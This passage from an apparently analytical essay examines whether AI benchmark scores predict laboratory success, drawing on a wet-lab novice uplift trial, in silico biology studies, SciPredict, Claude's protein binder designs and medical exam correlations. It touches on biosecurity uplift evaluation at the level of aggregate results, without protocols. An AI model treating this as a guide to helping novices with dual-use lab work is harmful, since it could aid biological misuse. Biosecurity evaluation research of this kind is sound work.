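Only nine people finished the core sequence, four with models and five without. The group with models did slightly better on all five tasks except plasmid assembly, and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They planned the analysis behind the pooled estimate in the last row after seeing the results, so that estimate deserves less weight than the first row.

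The models' test scores had suggested a bigger effect. Participants could use o3, which outscored 94% of the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. In a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's organizers describes that contrast as the reason for running the trial. The trial's data support some explanations for the smaller effect better than others.

### Why high scores brought little help

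One explanation is the size of the trial. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of 2.1. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasts were 12% and 27%, a ratio of about 2.3. Both ratios lie within the trial's interval, so the main result doesn't rule out the expected benefit. It does show that the work was much harder for novices than almost anyone had thought, with or without a model.

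The trial gives only limited support to another explanation, that the models supplied the knowledge but the novices lacked the physical technique. Cell culture depends heavily on sterile handling and on judging cells by eye, yet more than half of the people without models managed it, and it was the task on which models helped most clearly. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, so people can evidently learn some tacit knowledge from videos. Models did worst on plasmid assembly, which begins with a choice made at a computer.

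Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examined that choice in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). Participants had to select pieces of DNA that would fit together. In the group with access to LLMs, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 made the right plasmids, so the other 44 seemed to have failed in the lab work.

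The participants' notebooks, however, show that many had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 whose plan could have worked, 12 succeeded, or 41% instead of 21%. The transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice. Participants could also have made mistakes on their own, and the notebooks don't always show whether a mistake came from a model's advice.

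This is a problem for benchmarks, because Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on ProtocolQA and on cloning questions. Specialists write such questions, and they include the relevant details in the right terms. A novice may not know which details matter or recognize a wrong answer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models performed much worse with poor prompts than 2026 models do. About 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have helped. But using the models more did not predict success at cell culture, so encouraging people to use them more may not be enough.

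Models help novices more when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63–6.87) on eight sets of biology tasks. But models working alone often did better than the novices using them. A benchmark score measures what a model can do with a well-written question, and some of that ability is lost when the question comes from someone who doesn't know the field.

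The models in the trial are also old now. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, which is a good reason to expect them to help more. But no one seems to have repeated the trial with current models, and even with better advice on one step, 17 of those 29 people would still have had an assembly that failed for other reasons.

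### Trained scientists

A model that does well on Genome-Bench is a more natural fit for CRISPR specialists than for novices. Specialists can describe a problem precisely and reject bad advice, but they have less to learn. There is also less evidence about specialists than about novices. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but it helps them less in the laboratory. A survey of use can't show what the same researchers would have achieved without AI.

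METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a design that could link scores to results more directly. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same computer program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

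That was a small pilot on a computing task. The same design in a laboratory, with four or five models instead of two, would show whether the models with higher Genome-Bench scores help most. Rankings on BenchBench-Protocol and K-Bench can't show this, because nobody carried out the advice graded in those tests.

### Predicting the result of an experiment

SciPredict avoids most disputes about the answer key because its answers are experimental results. Specialists wrote its 405 tasks from biology, chemistry and physics papers published after March 2025, too late for most of the tested models to have trained on them. Each task describes the setup and the measurements, and the model has to predict what happened. About 40% of the tasks are multiple-choice, 32% need a written answer and 28% need a number. Sehwag and colleagues turned off web search so that models couldn't look up the papers.

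The models got between 14% and 26% right, and experts in their own specialties got about 20%. Even the low end somewhat overstates the models' ability, because random guessing on the multiple-choice tasks alone would earn 10 to 13% of the total if each has one correct answer among its three or four options.

Models generally did best on multiple-choice tasks and worst on numerical ones, but this could be because the formats covered different experiments. Sehwag and colleagues therefore reran the multiple-choice tasks without the options, and nearly all the models did worse on the same experiments. The size of the drop varied by model, so a ranking based on multiple-choice scores would not reliably hold for predictions made without options. This is the closest evidence so far on what Genome-Bench's format might hide, because the correct answers here are measurements rather than forum replies.

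An older study, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), found models well ahead of experts. Test-takers saw two versions of an abstract from a recent paper and had to pick the one with the real findings, so the correct result was always one of the two options and a blind guess would be right half the time. The two studies cover different fields and models, so the difference can't be attributed to the format alone, but it is what one would expect if models are better at recognizing a plausible result than at producing one.

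Knowing when to trust a prediction matters more to a laboratory than average accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues asked experts and models to rate how predictable each result was without doing the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on the results they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, but they were right more often on results that the experts rated more predictable. A laboratory could therefore use a model's predictions more safely if a scientist decided which ones to rely on, a kind of judgment that multiple-choice scores don't measure.

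Predicting results is also only part of planning research. An experiment is seldom worth doing if everyone can predict its outcome, so a good proposal is often one whose result a good forecaster would be unsure about.

### Experiments that models proposed

The most direct evidence comes from testing a model's suggestions in the laboratory. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that Claude had designed binders (small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target) for 15 targets. At least one design worked for 14 of them, and 22% to 35% of the individual designs bound, depending on the setup.

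Adaptyv, a protein-testing company, did the laboratory work. According to figures quoted in *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?* (Wilke, 2026), 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound, and 95% could be produced. The 95% production rate matched the best rate in an earlier Adaptyv competition with hundreds of expert designers. This is a useful comparison with humans, although the experts worked at a different time and producing a protein is easier than getting it to bind.

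It is harder to say how much Claude contributed to this success. Horsman (2026) points out in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that Claude ran specialist design programs that protein engineers already use. It followed a prompt of about 30,000 tokens, the length of a short manual, that explained which tools to use, how they fail and which scores to trust. The main run also used 12,500 hours of computing time on high-end processors.

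Horsman thinks the real advance is that someone who isn't a protein designer can now run such a campaign. To measure Claude's own contribution, researchers would need to run the same programs from a fixed script, and to run Claude without the expert's manual. Until then, the result is impressive evidence of what Claude, the programs and the manual can do together, but it is little evidence of whether a model's score on a knowledge test predicts good designs.

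Improving a protocol allows a cleaner comparison because the original can serve as the control. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5 had proposed changes to a standard cloning method and that the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio had tested them in rounds. The best combination produced 79 times as many verified clones as the original method from the same amount of DNA. Novices with models had failed at this kind of work a few months earlier. Here, trained people did the bench work, the method already worked, and the model received the results after each round. Any of these could explain the difference, and none is part of a Genome-Bench item.

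The unchanged method was a sound control for measuring the biological effect of the changes. Judging the reasoning behind them would require a comparison with a group of scientists given the same number of attempts, because a protocol that nobody has tried to optimize may still have easy improvements.

Boiko, MacKnight, Kline and Gomes described in *Nature* in 2023 a system based on GPT-4 that looked up, planned and ran two standard reactions with a laboratory robot. Analysis found the expected product both times. Chemists have run these reactions for decades, so the experiment shows that a model could turn known chemistry into working instructions. It did not measure any gain over a chemist's own plan. GPT-4 scored only 39% on GPQA that year, so a model with a modest test score could evidently still produce a useful result on familiar chemistry. High scores in 2025 likewise did not guarantee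 useful advice to novices.

### Why exams can work for doctors

The best argument for trusting scores comes from medicine, where doctors take multiple-choice exams and researchers can track their patients' outcomes. Norcini and colleagues (2014), in *Academic Medicine*, studied about 61,000 Pennsylvania hospital stays for heart attack or heart failure under doctors trained outside the United States. Patients' death rate was about 4% lower, in relative terms, for doctors who had scored one standard deviation higher on the clinical knowledge part of the licensing exam.

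Gray and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2024) studied nearly 7,000 newly trained hospital doctors. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the certification exam were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors during training were not significantly associated with patients' outcomes.

Medical exams share many of Genome-Bench's faults, yet their scores still predict doctors' results, apparently better than the judgment of people who watched the doctors work. This counts against dismissing a benchmark because it is multiple-choice.

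Part of the explanation is that every doctor in these studies had also spent years treating patients under supervision. The studies therefore compared people who already had at least basic practical skills, and left out anyone who could only pass exams. Models take the test without any such training, so we can't assume that a high-scoring model also has practical skills that someone has already checked.

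People also tend to acquire related skills together. A doctor learns about heart failure partly by seeing patients who have it, so doctors who know more facts have usually seen more cases. A model can be much better at one skill than at a related one, in a way that would be very odd in a person. In the test by Song and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 0.85 on planning syntheses and 0.23 on deducing structures from NMR data, two skills that a chemist learns in the same degree program. Training can also raise one score without raising others. Yin and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B's Genome-Bench score by 18 points in a single training run, whereas a medical student could hardly gain that much on a licensing exam without learning some medicine.

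Models differ from people here only in degree, since models also have general ability, which makes their scores rise together. But a correlation between scores and results is evidence only about the group in which it was measured. A correlation found among doctors can't be assumed to hold for models, and one found among the models of 2025 may not hold for later models that have trained on similar questions.

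There are too few models to measure the correlation between benchmark scores and laboratory results precisely. Gray and colleagues could compare thousands of doctors, but only a few dozen distinct models are in wide use, and many of them share training data. Estimating a correlation of 0.46 to within 0.1 either way would take about 240 unrelated models. Trials that test a handful of models with the same people on the same laboratory problem can't estimate the correlation precisely either, but they can show which of those models gets better results.
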